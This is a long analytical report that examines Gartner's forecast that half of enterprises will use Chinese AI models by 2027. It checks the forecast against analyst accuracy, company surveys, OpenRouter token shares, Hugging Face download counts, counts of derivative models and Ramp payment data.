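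A complete list of hits and misses would be better evidence. Nucleus Research's *Tech Predictions Accuracy Challenge* criticizes Gartner, IDC and Forrester for not having shown one. Nucleus competes with all three, though, so it had an interest in the comparison. Forrester now reviews some of its hits and misses from the previous year in *How Accurate Were Our Predictions For 2025?* It chooses and grades them itself, but it does admit to particular mistakes.

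The most careful independent research on Gartner's predictions examines how the firm treats them rather than how often they come true. *The business of expectations* (Pollock and Williams, 2010) combines a study of a council buying software with interviews and observation at industry conferences. At one conference, a Gartner analyst went through his old slides before an audience of more than 200. One slide, from 1996, predicted that distance learning would be "a mainstream activity on 80% of the campuses" by 2001. Ten years after the prediction, he asked who thought this had happened, and very few people raised their hands. He then asked how many had courses taught partly online, saw a few more hands, and concluded that part of it was coming.

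The audience laughed along, and the failed predictions apparently did him no harm. Pollock and Williams call such statements "visions let loose", provocations that analysts neither build on nor defend afterwards. They contrast them with the Magic Quadrant, Gartner's ranking of suppliers, where a bad position can cost a company sales. Suppliers dispute those rankings in detail, so Gartner's analysts have to be ready to justify them. Nobody has a comparable reason to dispute a percentage for 2027. The study is old and its conference scene involves a single analyst, but the difference in incentives remains.

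### Predictions as planning assumptions

Gartner answers doubts about quality by pointing to its review process. In its current statement on independence, Gartner says that analysts develop positions together, that other analysts around the world review every piece of content, and that management must review it before publication. These reviews are meant to find inconsistencies in method, data and conclusions. A senior analyst told Pollock and Williams that a document took him 42 days to publish and needed at least two peer reviews, and that up to 17 people might read something controversial.

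Review by colleagues should catch careless reasoning, and it makes the 50% figure unlikely to be one analyst's whim. But colleagues reviewing a prediction in 2026 can only judge whether it sounds reasonable, not whether it will come true. They learn little about their own judgement unless someone later scores the results, and Gartner's account doesn't describe any such scoring.

Gartner also defends the predictions themselves. Its *Top Strategic Predictions for 2019 and Beyond* advises clients to use them as planning assumptions, to watch for early signs that a prediction is becoming true or false, and to treat longer-range predictions as less probable. This is reasonable up to a point. A company deciding whether to write a policy on Chinese models needs to know whether these models will be rare or common among its competitors and suppliers. A rough number is enough for that, whether the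 share in 2027 turns out to be 42% or 58%.

It is a poor excuse for vague terms, however, because a planner needs to know what the number describes. If half of enterprises will have Chinese models in production, a company without one may soon face competitors with lower costs. If half will merely have tried one, its competitors' costs may not have changed. If the figure includes models hidden in suppliers' products, a company's first step is to ask its suppliers. The published forecast doesn't indicate which of these cases to plan for. Gartner's advice to watch for early signs has the same problem, since a client can't track a share without knowing what counts towards it. Paying clients may have the definitions, but most people who read the forecast in the press do not.

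Greg Morley, chief information officer of the British company United Living, told Tech Monitor that analysts' predictions are "an interesting read" but tend to be aspirational and suited to the biggest spenders. He would rather subscribe to an independent review of what the analysts got right and wrong.

A prediction can also help make itself true. Pollock and Williams discuss Moore's law, the 1960s prediction that microchips would keep growing more powerful at a steady rate, which chip makers adopted as a target. Gartner told Tech Monitor that it has more than 14,000 client enterprises, and since June 2026 it has advised chief information officers to consider Chinese suppliers. If a few thousand clients start a pilot because of that advice, they will bring the share closer to 50%. The effect is probably modest, because people like Morley are sceptical and there are far more enterprises in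 the world than Gartner clients.

### Region-specific AI platforms

Gartner also expects 35% of countries to be locked into region-specific AI platforms by 2027, up from 5%, which at first seems at odds with its forecast about Chinese models. It had already made this prediction in October 2025, when sovereignty was one of the three themes of its annual predictions (Gartner, 2025). If Gartner counts the 193 members of the United Nations, the number of countries would rise from about 10 to about 68. Gartner doesn't explain how to tell when a country is "locked in", so this prediction is harder to check than the one about Chinese models.

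One reason Gartner gives is that governments want alternatives to what it calls "the closed U.S. model", along with systems that fit local laws, languages and culture. Another is that it expects regional models to do better than global ones in education, legal compliance and public services, especially in languages other than English. Gartner estimates that by 2029, a country that wants its own complete set of AI infrastructure will have to spend at least 1% of its GDP on it.

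That cost is one reason both predictions could come true. A government that can't afford to train a large model from scratch can download a Chinese one and train it further on local laws and texts. Every enterprise that used the resulting regional platform might count towards the 50%. Chinese open weights suit this purpose well because they are an alternative to closed American models and nobody can withdraw a copy that a country already has.

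One prediction also counts countries, while the other counts enterprises. Many countries are small, and 35% of them might contain only a tenth of the world's enterprises. Even if none of those enterprises used a Chinese model, adoption by about 56% of the others would bring the worldwide share to 50%. The predictions would conflict seriously only if large economies adopted regional platforms that excluded Chinese models. If the locked-in countries had 35% of the world's enterprises and none of those enterprises used a Chinese model, 77% of enterprises elsewhere would have to use one for the worldwide share to reach 50%.

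Gartner's advice for dealing with regional platforms would make Chinese models easier to add. Gartner tells chief information officers to install a software layer that can switch between language models from different regions and suppliers. A company with this layer can try a Chinese model by changing little more than its settings, if its security department and the law allow it.

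## Surveys of companies

Very few surveys have asked companies whether they use Chinese models. The most direct is *KI aus China?* (roughly, "AI from China?"), published in 2026 by Bitkom, Germany's digital industry association. It reports that among German companies that use AI, 2% use DeepSeek and 1% use Qwen. No published survey appears to count the companies that ban Chinese models.

Three other surveys cover related questions. *2025: The State of Generative AI in the Enterprise* (Tully, Redfern and colleagues, 2025) reports a survey in which the American venture firm Menlo Ventures asked companies how they divide their AI work among models. Bitkom's *Durchbruch bei Künstlicher Intelligenz* ("Breakthrough in artificial intelligence", 2025) includes a question about where AI providers come from. Jiang's *US and European users open to Chinese AI models like DeepSeek* describes a survey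 of AI users by Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models.

| Survey | Date | Respondents | Question | Result for Chinese models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bitkom | July and August 2026 | 603 German companies with 20 or more employees | "Which of the following AI applications do you use in your company?" | DeepSeek 2%, Qwen 1% (of companies using AI) |
| Tully and colleagues | November 2025 | 495 AI decision-makers at American enterprises | What share of your AI work does each model handle? (paraphrase) | 1% of use |
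| Bitkom | July and August 2025 | 604 German companies with 20 or more employees | How do you rate the AI provider's country of origin? (paraphrase) | 18% favour China |
| Jiang | August 2025 | More than 1,000 AI users worldwide | Would you use a Chinese model? (paraphrase) | Yes: 71% in the US, 87% in the EU |

### German companies

Bitkom's percentages for DeepSeek and Qwen cover only companies that use AI, which made up 57% of those surveyed, according to *Erstmals nutzt die Mehrheit der Unternehmen KI* (2026). About 1.7% of all the surveyed companies, or roughly ten of 603, therefore used DeepSeek or Qwen, and fewer if some used both. Bitkom warns that percentages this low have a considerable margin of error. The 95% confidence interval for ten companies is 0.9% to 3.0%.

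Even the top of that range is below Gartner's 5% for 2025. On the smooth curve that reaches 19% at the end of 2026, the share would already have been about 11% when Bitkom surveyed companies. For half of German companies to have a Chinese model by the end of 2027, the odds that a company has one would have to rise almost 60-fold in 17 months.

AI use has spread quickly among German companies, but more slowly than Gartner's forecast requires Chinese models to spread worldwide. The share of German companies using AI rose from 20% in 2024 to 36% in 2025 and 57% in 2026, so the odds of a company using it grew about 2.3-fold a year. The forecast requires the odds for Chinese models to grow 4.4-fold a year. Chinese models could spread faster than AI did in Germany, because a company that already uses AI can add another model more easily than a newcomer can start.

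The German result probably understates the use of Chinese models among the large companies that buy Gartner's research. Most companies with 20 or more employees have a workforce much closer to 20 than to 2,000, and a model can be rare among them but common among big firms. Anthropic's Claude is the best example. Only 3% of the AI-using companies in Bitkom's survey had it, no more than had a Chinese model. *Leaders, gainers and unexpected winners in the Enterprise AI arms race* (Wang, Kahl and Xu, 2026), published in January, reports a survey by the venture firm Andreessen Horowitz in which 44% of large companies had Anthropic's models in production. The figures for OpenAI are almost the same in both surveys, at 76% for ChatGPT in Germany and 78% for OpenAI's models in the large companies.

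Claude is strongest in software development, and Chinese open-weight models also appeal mostly to software developers. They may therefore follow Claude's pattern rather than ChatGPT's. If so, large companies would have them far more often than Bitkom's 2% and 1% suggest. This is only a possibility, because Bitkom's release doesn't break the answers down by company size.

German companies also use AI mainly in departments that would have little reason to choose a model. In 2025, 88% of the companies using AI in Bitkom's survey used it for customer contact and 57% for marketing and communication, while 2% used it in the IT department and 12% built it into their own products. A marketing team usually buys a finished tool and gains nothing from being able to download a model's weights. Of all companies surveyed, 53% named a lack of technical knowledge as one of the biggest obstacles to using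 AI.

### American and multinational companies

Menlo surveyed senior executives and technical leaders who buy or develop AI at companies that already use it. Tully and colleagues estimate from the answers that Chinese open-weight models handled 1% of the companies' API use, about a tenth of the share handled by all open-weight models. They describe enterprises as "particularly cautious" about Chinese models but found that the models were gaining popularity among start-ups.

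A 1% share of use could come from many companies or few. If all companies used the same amount of AI and those with a Chinese model used it for a fifth of their AI work, 5% of companies would have one. If they used it for a tenth, the figure would be 10%. Menlo counted only production use, so including companies that were testing a Chinese model would raise these figures. Its sample also left out companies without AI, and including them would lower the figures. Gartner's 5% for 2025 is therefore plausible for enterprises outside China, although Menlo's data can't confirm it.

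The same survey gives less support to the expected rise. Open-weight models from all countries fell from 19% of enterprise use in 2024 to 11% in 2025. Tully and colleagues attribute the decline partly to the lack of a major release of Meta's Llama after April 2025. Llama was still the most widely used open-weight model in enterprises. Its users could switch to Chinese models, but few had done so by November 2025.

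Andreessen Horowitz's survey covered 100 executives at companies with annual revenue of at least $500 million, in North America, Europe, Asia and Australia. The article's text does not mention Chinese developers, but it reports whether companies prefer open or closed models. More than a third preferred closed ones, and that preference had grown steadily since March 2024. The executives said that closed models improve quickly, that their own companies lack AI specialists and, to the surprise of Wang and colleagues, that closed models offer better data security. Many executives apparently trust OpenAI or Anthropic to protect their data better than their own staff could, despite the control that self-hosting gives.

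The executives also reported that the total costs of open and closed models were converging, which weakens the cost argument that Gartner's analyst made for Chinese models. Both American surveys predate the Chinese releases of 2026, so opinion may have changed since. Nolan (2026) reported in August that more enterprises were warming to Chinese models, which are much cheaper and easier to adapt. According to Quartz (2026), American companies using the model router OpenRouter have sent more than 30% of their tokens to Chinese models every week since early February, though OpenRouter's customers are not a representative sample of enterprises.

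Large companies can adopt a new supplier quickly when they want to. Wang and colleagues write that Anthropic grew "25% in enterprise penetration" from May 2025. If they mean 25 percentage points, the share of these companies using Anthropic rose from 19% to 44% in about eight months, and the odds of use grew faster than Gartner's forecast requires for Chinese models. If they mean a 25% relative increase, the share rose from about 35% to 44%, and the odds grew much more slowly than the forecast requires.

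### Objections to Chinese models

The German survey from 2025 comes closest to measuring refusal. An AI provider's country of origin mattered to 88% of the companies. Bitkom (2025) asked all 604 of them to rate a list of countries, and 93% favoured Germany, 51% the United States, 43% Japan, 19% Ukraine and 18% China. No company would consider an AI from Russia. The 82% that did not favour China do not necessarily refuse to use Chinese models.

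German companies' stated preferences have also been a poor guide to what they use. A year after 93% of them favoured German AI, 6% of AI-using companies were using the AI functions of the German software company SAP. None reported using models from France's Mistral, the leading European developer, while use of ChatGPT had risen from 70% to 76%. Convenience and quality seem to have mattered more than origin, which could also help a Chinese model if it were good enough and easy to buy.

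Many objections concern where a model runs rather than who trained it. In the Artificial Analysis survey, more than half of the American and European respondents would use a Chinese model only on infrastructure outside Chinese control. If that holds for each group, at most 21% of the Americans and 37% of the Europeans would accept one on Chinese infrastructure. Those figures are much closer to Bitkom's 18% than the headline 71% and 87% are. Some of the remaining gap may arise because Bitkom asked about the provider, and a company that rents Qwen from a German cloud firm has a German provider.

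The German page *Open-Source-KI in Unternehmen* quotes a passage that seems to come from Menlo's earlier report on the model market, published about halfway through the year (Menlo Ventures, 2025). The passage also attributes open models' stagnating share partly to "enterprise reluctance to use APIs from Chinese companies". The other reasons it gives are that the models are technically complex to deploy and trailed the best closed ones by nine to 12 months. A Western cloud provider can remove the objection to Chinese APIs and much of the deployment difficulty by hosting the model itself, but not the performance gap, which changes with every release.

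Changing where a Chinese model runs doesn't necessarily solve the problem of reputation. *As US battles China on AI, some companies choose Chinese* reports that Mark Barton, chief technology officer of OMNIUX, was considering Qwen but thought some of his clients might be uncomfortable with Chinese-made AI, even for specific tasks.

Government decisions influence companies that no ban covers. DeepSeek is among Australia's ten most blocked AI tools, and Information Age reports that the broadcaster ABC, Australia Post and the broadband company NBN Co blocked it although the federal ban on government devices didn't require them to. The security researcher Ray Canzanese called it "doubtless" that such decisions affect private organisations too. The ranking doesn't show what share of companies block DeepSeek, and a company that blocks DeepSeek's website can still allow a copy of the model on its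 own servers.

Distrust of foreign suppliers could also help Chinese developers take business from American companies. Gartner (2025) surveyed more than 2,500 chief information officers and technology executives. Half of those outside the United States expected regional factors to change which suppliers they work with, compared with 31% of those inside it. But an executive in Paris who wants to depend less on American suppliers may look for a European one rather than a Chinese one. Gartner's own prediction about region-specific platforms assumes that many countries will make a similar choice.

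### How many companies have room for several models

A company that uses a single AI tool from an American supplier would have to replace it or add a second to include a Chinese model. Most large companies already use several models. In the survey by Wang and colleagues, 81% used at least three model families in testing or production, up from 68% less than a year earlier. Replacing a supplier is less common. According to National Law Review's *Enterprise LLM Spend Reaches $8.4B as Anthropic Overtakes OpenAI*, a summary of Menlo's mid-2025 report, only 11% of teams had changed providers in the past year, while 66% had moved to a newer model from the same provider.

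OpenAI, Anthropic and Google can supply three of a company's models, so a Chinese model would often be the fourth. That is a small obstacle for a company with dozens of teams, but a bigger one for the typical German company in Bitkom's 2025 survey. Of the companies using AI, 24% had one application, 27% had two, 24% had three and 8% had four or more. The remaining 17% couldn't or wouldn't answer. Companies with at least three applications made up about a third of AI users and 12% of all companies. If the pattern was the same in 2026, growth in AI use would have raised their share to about 18% of all companies.

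Gartner's figure of 22% for organisations that have scaled AI is similar, although it measures how extensively organisations use AI, not the variety of models they use. If all of those organisations included a Chinese model by 2027, 36% of the rest would also have to include one for the forecast to come true. The rest include companies with one pilot project, companies whose only AI came with their office software, and some with no AI.

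Agents would give companies a stronger reason to look for cheap models, since an agent may call a model dozens of times to finish one task. But only 16% of Gartner's respondents had built agents into products or services, according to China Daily. In a separate survey by Tully and colleagues, 16% of enterprise AI deployments were true agents, meaning systems that plan, act, observe the result and adjust. Most of the rest followed a fixed sequence of steps around a single model call. Such a system often costs little to run, so replacing its model would save little.

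Companies show few signs of suddenly broadening their use of AI in 2026. In April, IDC found that organisations which had expected to move from early, selective use of AI to more advanced use largely hadn't done so, according to IEEE ComSoc's *IDC Survey of Networking Leaders*. IDC blames older infrastructure that can't handle the data these systems need. In a survey of 603 German companies, nine in ten said they were only beginning with AI, and none believed they were already using its full potential, according to dpa-AFX's *Mehrheit der Unternehmen nutzt KI* (2026).

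The share of companies using Chinese models also can't exceed the share using any AI. In Germany, 57% of companies use AI, so 88% of those would have to use a Chinese model for the share of all companies to reach half. If the odds of using AI keep growing 2.3-fold a year, about 75% of companies will use it by the summer of 2027, and two thirds of those would have to use a Chinese model. The forecast is much easier to meet among big multinationals, because nearly all of them already use AI.

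### What respondents don't know or don't report

Surveys miss many of the models inside suppliers' products. Tully and colleagues found that companies buy 76% of their AI applications and build the rest. Bitkom's interviewers read out a list that mixed products such as Copilot with models such as Llama. A company whose customer service software runs on Qwen would most likely have named the software's brand or chosen nothing from the list.

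According to Gartner, roughly 11% of organisations don't know what their own function spent on AI in 2025. Someone who doesn't know how much a department spent on AI is unlikely to know which developer trained each model it used.

Employees also use tools that nobody in management chose. In a separate Bitkom survey of the German population, 8% of people who use AI used DeepSeek, four times the share among AI-using companies. Most of that use may be private, but some of it probably takes place at work, where monitoring software can detect it. DeepSeek accounted for about 85% of the use of Chinese tools that Harmonic Security detected in Britain and the United States in 2025, according to IT Brief UK's *Nearly 8% of UK & US staff use Chinese GenAI at work* (2025). But Harmonic Security counted visits to web services and left out models that companies host themselves, which a survey is more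 likely to capture because an IT director would probably know about them.

Some companies may prefer to keep quiet about using Chinese models. *As US battles China on AI, some companies choose Chinese* gives an unnamed American entrepreneur's reasons for using Qwen. A company that fears its customers' reaction also has little reason to tell a telephone interviewer that it uses DeepSeek. Still, such underreporting seems unlikely to hide a large part of the market. Even if only one in three German companies with a Chinese model admitted to it, the true share would be about 5%.

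Counting trials, by contrast, can raise the figures. Anthropic's share among large companies was 44% counting only production use and more than 63% including tests. Bitkom asked which applications companies "use", so some respondents may have counted short trials that others left out.

Menlo and Andreessen Horowitz also have money at stake, and each firm's survey puts a company it has invested in first. Menlo's gives Anthropic 40% of enterprise spending on language models and OpenAI 27%, while Andreessen Horowitz's gives OpenAI about 56%. The results need not be dishonest. Andreessen Horowitz left out AI coding start-ups, which are among Anthropic's biggest customers, and an outside panel of about 1,000 companies from the data firm Yipit shows a similar lead for OpenAI in the number of companies using it. But the two surveys were taken within a few months of each other and differ by a factor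 of two on OpenAI's share, so an estimate of 1% for Chinese models could easily be off by more than that. Both firms would gain if enterprises stayed with American models, though Menlo also owns part of OpenRouter, which earns money when its customers use Chinese ones.

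## Records of actual use

Computers also log which models people use, and a log doesn't depend on what an executive knows or is willing to admit. Model routers count tokens, download sites count copies of a model's weights, and expense software records which suppliers a company pays. But Gartner's forecast concerns the share of enterprises, and very few of these records count companies.

### How OpenRouter counts tokens

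Most published figures on the use of Chinese models outside China come from OpenRouter, which gives customers access to hundreds of models through one account. The customer's software sends a request that names a model. OpenRouter forwards the request to a company that runs the model, returns the answer, and logs the number of tokens in both, including any reasoning text. A programmer who sends 50,000 tokens of code and gets back a 500-token correction adds 50,500 tokens to the model's total. An AI agent that resends the code at each of 40 steps adds about two million.

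*State of AI* (Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues, 2025), a study by staff at OpenRouter and Andreessen Horowitz, analysed more than 100 trillion tokens of OpenRouter traffic. It describes the users as millions of developers and end users, and more than half of the usage came from outside the United States. Coding and creative role-play were especially popular. A bank or a car maker is unlikely to use a model for role-play, so a good part of the traffic probably comes from individuals and from small companies that make apps for them.

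Aubakirova and colleagues assign each account to the country where it is billed. A multinational that pays from one office is therefore counted in that office's country, even if its programmers work elsewhere.

### The Chinese share of OpenRouter's tokens

In late 2024, Chinese open-weight models handled as little as 1.2% of OpenRouter's weekly tokens. Aubakirova and colleagues found that their share averaged 13% over the year to November 2025 and approached 30% in some weeks, with most of the growth in the second half of 2025.

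Some accounts put Chinese models' share of use in 2026 at 61%, but that figure dates from early in the year and covers only the ten most-used models. Chinese models processed 5.3 trillion of the 8.7 trillion tokens handled by those ten, according to Aigazine (2026). *The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) gives a higher figure of 72.7% for January 2026, but it counts only the ten most-used open-weight models, which leaves out Claude, Gemini and most of OpenAI's models.

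CodeSOTA's *One year of OpenRouter* (2026) follows the nine largest developers over the year to 14 April 2026. The Chinese share of their tokens rose from 15% to 52%. Total volume grew about 11-fold, so the other developers' tokens also grew, about sixfold. Most of the Chinese gain therefore came from new traffic and did not require customers to abandon American models.

The most recent figures come from Yicai Global's *Chinese LLMs Rank First in Call Volume on OpenRouter*. In the week to 22 November 2026, OpenRouter processed 210 trillion tokens, about 29 times as many as in a week one year earlier. Six of the nine most-used models were Chinese and processed 111.16 trillion tokens, while the other three were American and processed 19.21 trillion. The six Chinese models therefore processed 85% of the tokens in the top nine and 53% of all tokens. The total Chinese share was higher, because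 some of the 80 trillion tokens outside the top nine must also have gone to Chinese models. If half of them did, the share was about 72%.

| Period | Chinese share | Tokens covered |
|---|---|---|
| Late 2024, lowest week | 1.2% | All (Chinese open-weight models only) |
| November 2024 to November 2025 | 13% on average | All (Chinese open-weight models only) |
| Early 2026 | 61% | Ten most-used models |
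| Mid-April 2026 | 52% | Nine largest developers |
| 7 to 13 September 2026 | At least 48% | All |
| 5 to 11 October 2026 | At least 50% | All |
| 16 to 22 November 2026 | At least 53% | All |

The September row uses the totals in Yicai Global's *Chinese LLMs Top US Rivals in Call Volume on OpenRouter*, and the October row uses those reported by Chu (2026) in *Led by DeepSeek, Chinese AI models take top five positions*. Week-to-week changes are not very reliable. Chu writes that Chinese models' tokens rose by 51% in one October week while the platform's total rose by 3.6%, which would mean 29 trillion more tokens for Chinese models but only six trillion more for all models together. Unless other models lost a great deal of traffic that week, much of the rise probably came from Chinese models that were not counted until they entered the ranking.

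One model, DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash-1017, processed 65 trillion tokens in the November week, or 31% of all tokens on OpenRouter. That is more than three times the combined total of the three American models in the top nine, and nine times what the whole platform processed in a week a year earlier.

### The claim about 46% of "US enterprise" traffic

Chinese models' share of the tokens "used by U.S. companies" through OpenRouter peaked at 46% during a run of weeks above 30% that began in February, according to a CNBC report quoted by Human Progress. The share had averaged 11% over the previous 12 months, and only 4.5% in the first half of 2025. IT之家's *Claude等AI失宠* (2026), a Chinese news item, dates the CNBC report to 7 July 2026. Several websites present the 46% peak as Chinese models' share of token traffic from American enterprises.

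Other sites then changed the wording. Two days after CNBC's report, Pritchard (2026) called the same tokens "US enterprise token traffic" in *Chinese AI Models*. Park (2026) also wrote of enterprises in *Chinese AI Models Now Capture Up to 46%*, and the headline doesn't mention OpenRouter. The Decoder's *Chinese AI models regularly pass 30 percent on OpenRouter* instead gave 46% as a share of all traffic on OpenRouter.

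The 46% is a share of the tokens that US companies of unknown size sent through one router, OpenRouter. CNBC's passage gives no reason to think that these companies are mostly enterprises. OpenRouter knows each account's billing location, but Aubakirova and colleagues don't describe any way of sorting accounts by company size. US companies also include small start-ups, and one of the customers in CNBC's report is Lindy, an AI start-up that moved all its traffic from Claude to DeepSeek.

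CNBC's figure was also out of date within weeks. Fortune (2026) gives a record 58% for American firms by mid-July, and eWeek's *Chinese AI Models Capture 60% of U.S. Business Token Usage on OpenRouter* (2026) cites an estimate of 63% for the first week of that month. Either the share jumped 17 points just as CNBC was publishing, or the later reports used a different count. Either way, the share is clearly rising, and American companies on OpenRouter now seem to use Chinese models about as heavily as its other customers do.

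### Traffic that a router doesn't see

OpenRouter's figures leave out the developers' own APIs, cloud platforms, models that companies host themselves, and consumer apps and websites, as Yicai Global acknowledges. Requests to a self-hosted model go to servers that the company controls, so OpenRouter can't count them. A bank that hosts Qwen itself could process a trillion tokens a week and appear in public records as a single download.

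This omission makes the Chinese share on OpenRouter too low as an estimate for the whole market, but the omission of direct purchases makes it too high. A company that wants GPT or Claude can buy it from the developer or its usual cloud supplier without a router, while American users of Chinese models more often go through an intermediary. Michigan Public's *American AI is expensive. Some startups are turning to cheap Chinese models* (2026) reports that some host the models themselves, but many pay hosting companies such as Featherless and OpenRouter so that their data stays in the United States.

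For American enterprises, leaving out direct purchases probably causes a much larger error than undercounting self-hosting. In Menlo's 2025 survey, open-weight models of any origin handled only 11% of enterprise use, so even a large undercount of self-hosting would involve a small part of the market. Longpre, Akiki and colleagues (2025) decided against using OpenRouter as a source for *Economies of Open Intelligence* because they found its selection of models and its user base too limited, and its figures skewed towards models that lack an API elsewhere. OpenRouter's size and global reach don't make its customers typical, although Aubakirova and colleagues call the platform a representative lens on the use of language models.

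Estimates for whole countries are rare. *How China overtook the US in AI token usage*, from the Shanghai University of Finance and Economics, compares about three trillion tokens a day on OpenRouter with 140 trillion a day in China. At that time, only about one trillion of OpenRouter's daily tokens went to Chinese models. OpenRouter has since grown to 30 trillion tokens a day, but companies in China still use Chinese models almost entirely outside it. If Gartner's worldwide total includes those companies, OpenRouter's data leave out most of them.

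### What a download count contains

Hugging Face, the main website for sharing open-weight models, publishes download counts. Lambert and Brand define a download as any request to the server that holds a model's files. The request can come from a person trying the model, but it often comes from a program.

Software testing produces many of these requests. When programmers change a program, an automated system typically starts a clean machine, installs what the program needs, runs a set of tests and deletes the machine. If a test needs a language model, the system may download it again each time. A team that runs such a test 50 times a day would generate more than 18,000 downloads a year without using the model for any real work, while the bank in the earlier example would generate one. Programmers prefer small models for testing because they load quickly, so automation inflates the counts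 of small models most.

Longpre and colleagues, a team that included researchers from MIT and Hugging Face, tried to filter out this noise. They had access to the site's internal logs for June 2020 to August 2025, which cover 2.2 billion downloads of 851,000 models. They counted at most one download per user per day and dropped models with fewer than 200 total downloads. Their main comparison also excluded downloads of models more than a year old. Old models can stay high in the raw counts because some programs still download them automatically. For example, vLLM, a widely used program for running language models, downloads the small model OPT-125M for its tests, although hardly anyone uses that model any more.

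After this filtering, Chinese developers had 17.1% of the downloads of models created between August 2024 and August 2025, and American developers had 15.8%. Unaffiliated users had 33.8%, and international or online groups had 23.8%. Many of these users and groups repackage other developers' models. The largest, lmstudio-community, had 16.4% of downloads, and Longpre and colleagues say it converts models into formats that run more efficiently. A download of its version of Qwen would apparently count for lmstudio-community and not for Alibaba. Crediting the original developers could change both national shares a great deal, so the 1.3-point gap is too small to show which country was ahead.

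The 17.1% also covers every type of model on the site, including those that generate images or recognise speech. Lambert and Brand tracked only about 1,500 leading language models, but found that Chinese models had a 56% share of downloads by March 2026, with a cumulative 1.15 billion compared with 723 million for American models and 163 million for European ones. They had filtered data only up to July 2025 and used unfiltered counts after that, so automated downloads may have inflated the later growth.

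| Count | Models covered | Chinese share |
|---|---|---|
| Longpre and colleagues | All types, created August 2024 to August 2025 | 17.1% |
| Report of December 2025, cited by The Decoder | Popular new models | Over 44% |
| Lambert and Brand | About 1,500 language models, November 2023 to March 2026 | 56% |

The middle figure appears in an article by The Decoder (2026). The largest of the three shares is more than three times the smallest, mostly because the counts include different things. According to Lambert and Brand, Chinese models overtook American ones in late July 2025, and the other two counts also put China ahead by the end of that year. Chinese models have therefore likely led in downloads since the second half of 2025, though the size of the lead depends on the method.

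Alibaba's Qwen models had been downloaded 942 million times by March 2026, which was 82% of all downloads of Chinese models and almost twice as many as Meta's Llama had. In February 2026 alone, Qwen had 153.6 million downloads, more than double the combined total of the next eight developers. Much of this comes from small models. Six of the smallest Qwen3 models, with between 0.6 and 8 billion parameters, had about as many downloads that month as all models from OpenAI, Nvidia, Mistral, Moonshot, MiniMax and Z.ai combined. Models this small are useful for research, testing and simple tasks, and some run on an ordinary laptop.

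The results are different for large models. Lambert and Brand compare each model's downloads with a target for its size class and age. Two American models, OpenAI's GPT-OSS 120B and Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Super, had about 17 to 20 times their targets, while DeepSeek V3.2 and Z.ai's GLM 4.7 fell well below theirs. A company that wants to host a powerful model for its employees would choose from these large models. But few companies own the machines to run them, and DeepSeek and Z.ai also sell access to their models, so low downloads don't necessarily mean low use.

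### Derivative models and research papers

People who train an open-weight model further and upload the result to Hugging Face can record which model they started from. Stanford researchers found that 63% of new fine-tuned models in September 2025 had Chinese base models, according to BestHub's *Chinese LLMs Surge Ahead* (2026). In Lambert and Brand's count, the Chinese share rose from 10% in November 2023 to 70% in February 2026. Qwen alone had 69%, and Llama had fallen from a peak of 44% to 11%.

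Counts of Qwen derivatives vary. In *Two Loops*, a paper for a commission of the US Congress, Luong (2026) counts more than 100,000, while BestHub counts more than 200,000. BestHub doesn't explain its count, so Luong's is safer to use. Lambert and Brand include a derivative only if it has more than five downloads and names its base model, and they exclude copies that only convert a model to another format. Even with these filters, they attribute a jump in Qwen's share in June 2024 mostly to spam.

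Derivatives are better evidence of use than downloads, because training a model further takes some effort, but they are still poor evidence of enterprise use. One hobbyist can upload dozens of variants, while a company that trains Qwen on its own contracts will normally keep the result private. The public count therefore leaves out the derivatives that would matter most for Gartner's forecast. It does show that Qwen has become the usual starting point for people who adapt open models, including those who make products that enterprises buy.

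Scientific papers also record model use, because researchers have to state which models they used. *Who Uses Open-Weight Models?* (2026) found Qwen in 62.1% of the 2026 papers that used more than one family of models. This is the closest measured parallel to the inclusion that Gartner forecasts. The paper warns against reading inclusion as a primary choice. A research team that compares ten models will often include Qwen even if it relies on another for its main results, and a company that tests many models could come to include a Chinese one in the same way. Unlike research groups, however, most companies need permission from a security department to download Qwen.

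### American companies that pay for access

Ramp, an American company that provides corporate cards and expense software, counts businesses instead of tokens. Its data cover payments by more than 50,000 companies. *Our latest data on China vs. the American AI Labs* (2026), by Ramp's lead economist, Ara Kharazian, uses payments to model-serving platforms as a rough measure of the use of open-weight and Chinese models. These platforms, which include routers such as OpenRouter, give a customer access to hundreds of models.

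In January 2026, 4.5% of the businesses that spent money on AI paid such a platform. The share was 5.8% in June and, according to Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis*, 6.1% in July. Kharazian's later update, *Cracks in the AI Thesis Part 2*, reported 6.4% of AI-spending businesses, or 3.6% of all businesses. He adds that the true figure for open-weight models is probably lower, because the platforms also offer closed models. Some of their customers may never have used a Chinese model.

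Direct payments to Chinese developers are much rarer. The Decoder reports that 0.3% of American companies in Ramp's data paid DeepSeek at the height of excitement over R1 in January 2025, and that the share quickly fell to 0.1%. DeepSeek topped Ramp's list of fast-growing suppliers in June 2026, but a supplier starting with so few customers can grow very quickly and still have few.

Ramp's method also misses Chinese models that a company hosts itself, rents from a cloud provider such as Amazon or gets inside another supplier's product. Ramp's customers are a non-random sample of American businesses, and many are too small to be enterprises. Its 6.4% figure could therefore be too high or too low, though the companies whose use it misses probably outnumber the platform customers who use only closed models.

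In June, 96.4% of the companies that paid for these platforms also paid OpenAI or Anthropic. This supports the idea behind Gartner's forecast that companies add Chinese models to the ones they already have instead of replacing them. But the platforms' customers are unusual. They spent a median of $248 per employee on AI that month, about 23 times as much as the median business that spends on AI.

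### How a few companies can account for most tokens

Ramp's 6% and OpenRouter's 53% can both be right. Suppose 1,000 companies of equal size use AI, and 60 of them, or 6%, use Chinese models. Each of the 60 uses 23 times as many tokens as each of the other 940, in line with the difference in spending that Ramp found, and sends 90% of those tokens to Chinese models. If the other 940 use one unit each, the 60 use 1,380 units, and Chinese models process 1,242 of the 2,320 units, or 54% of all tokens.

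Now suppose only the 60 heavy users buy through a router, while the others buy directly from OpenAI or Anthropic. The Chinese share in the router's figures would be 90%, and it would stay at 90% if the number of ordinary companies doubled or if half of them adopted a self-hosted Chinese model.

Chinese models can also have a small share of tokens even when many companies use them. If all companies used the same number of tokens and half of them sent 2% of theirs to Chinese models, those models would process 1% of all tokens, the share that Menlo estimated for American enterprises in 2025. Airbnb, for example, told CNBC that its AI runs primarily on American models and that its use of Chinese ones is "limited" (Cheng, 2026, *China's cheap AI flood*).

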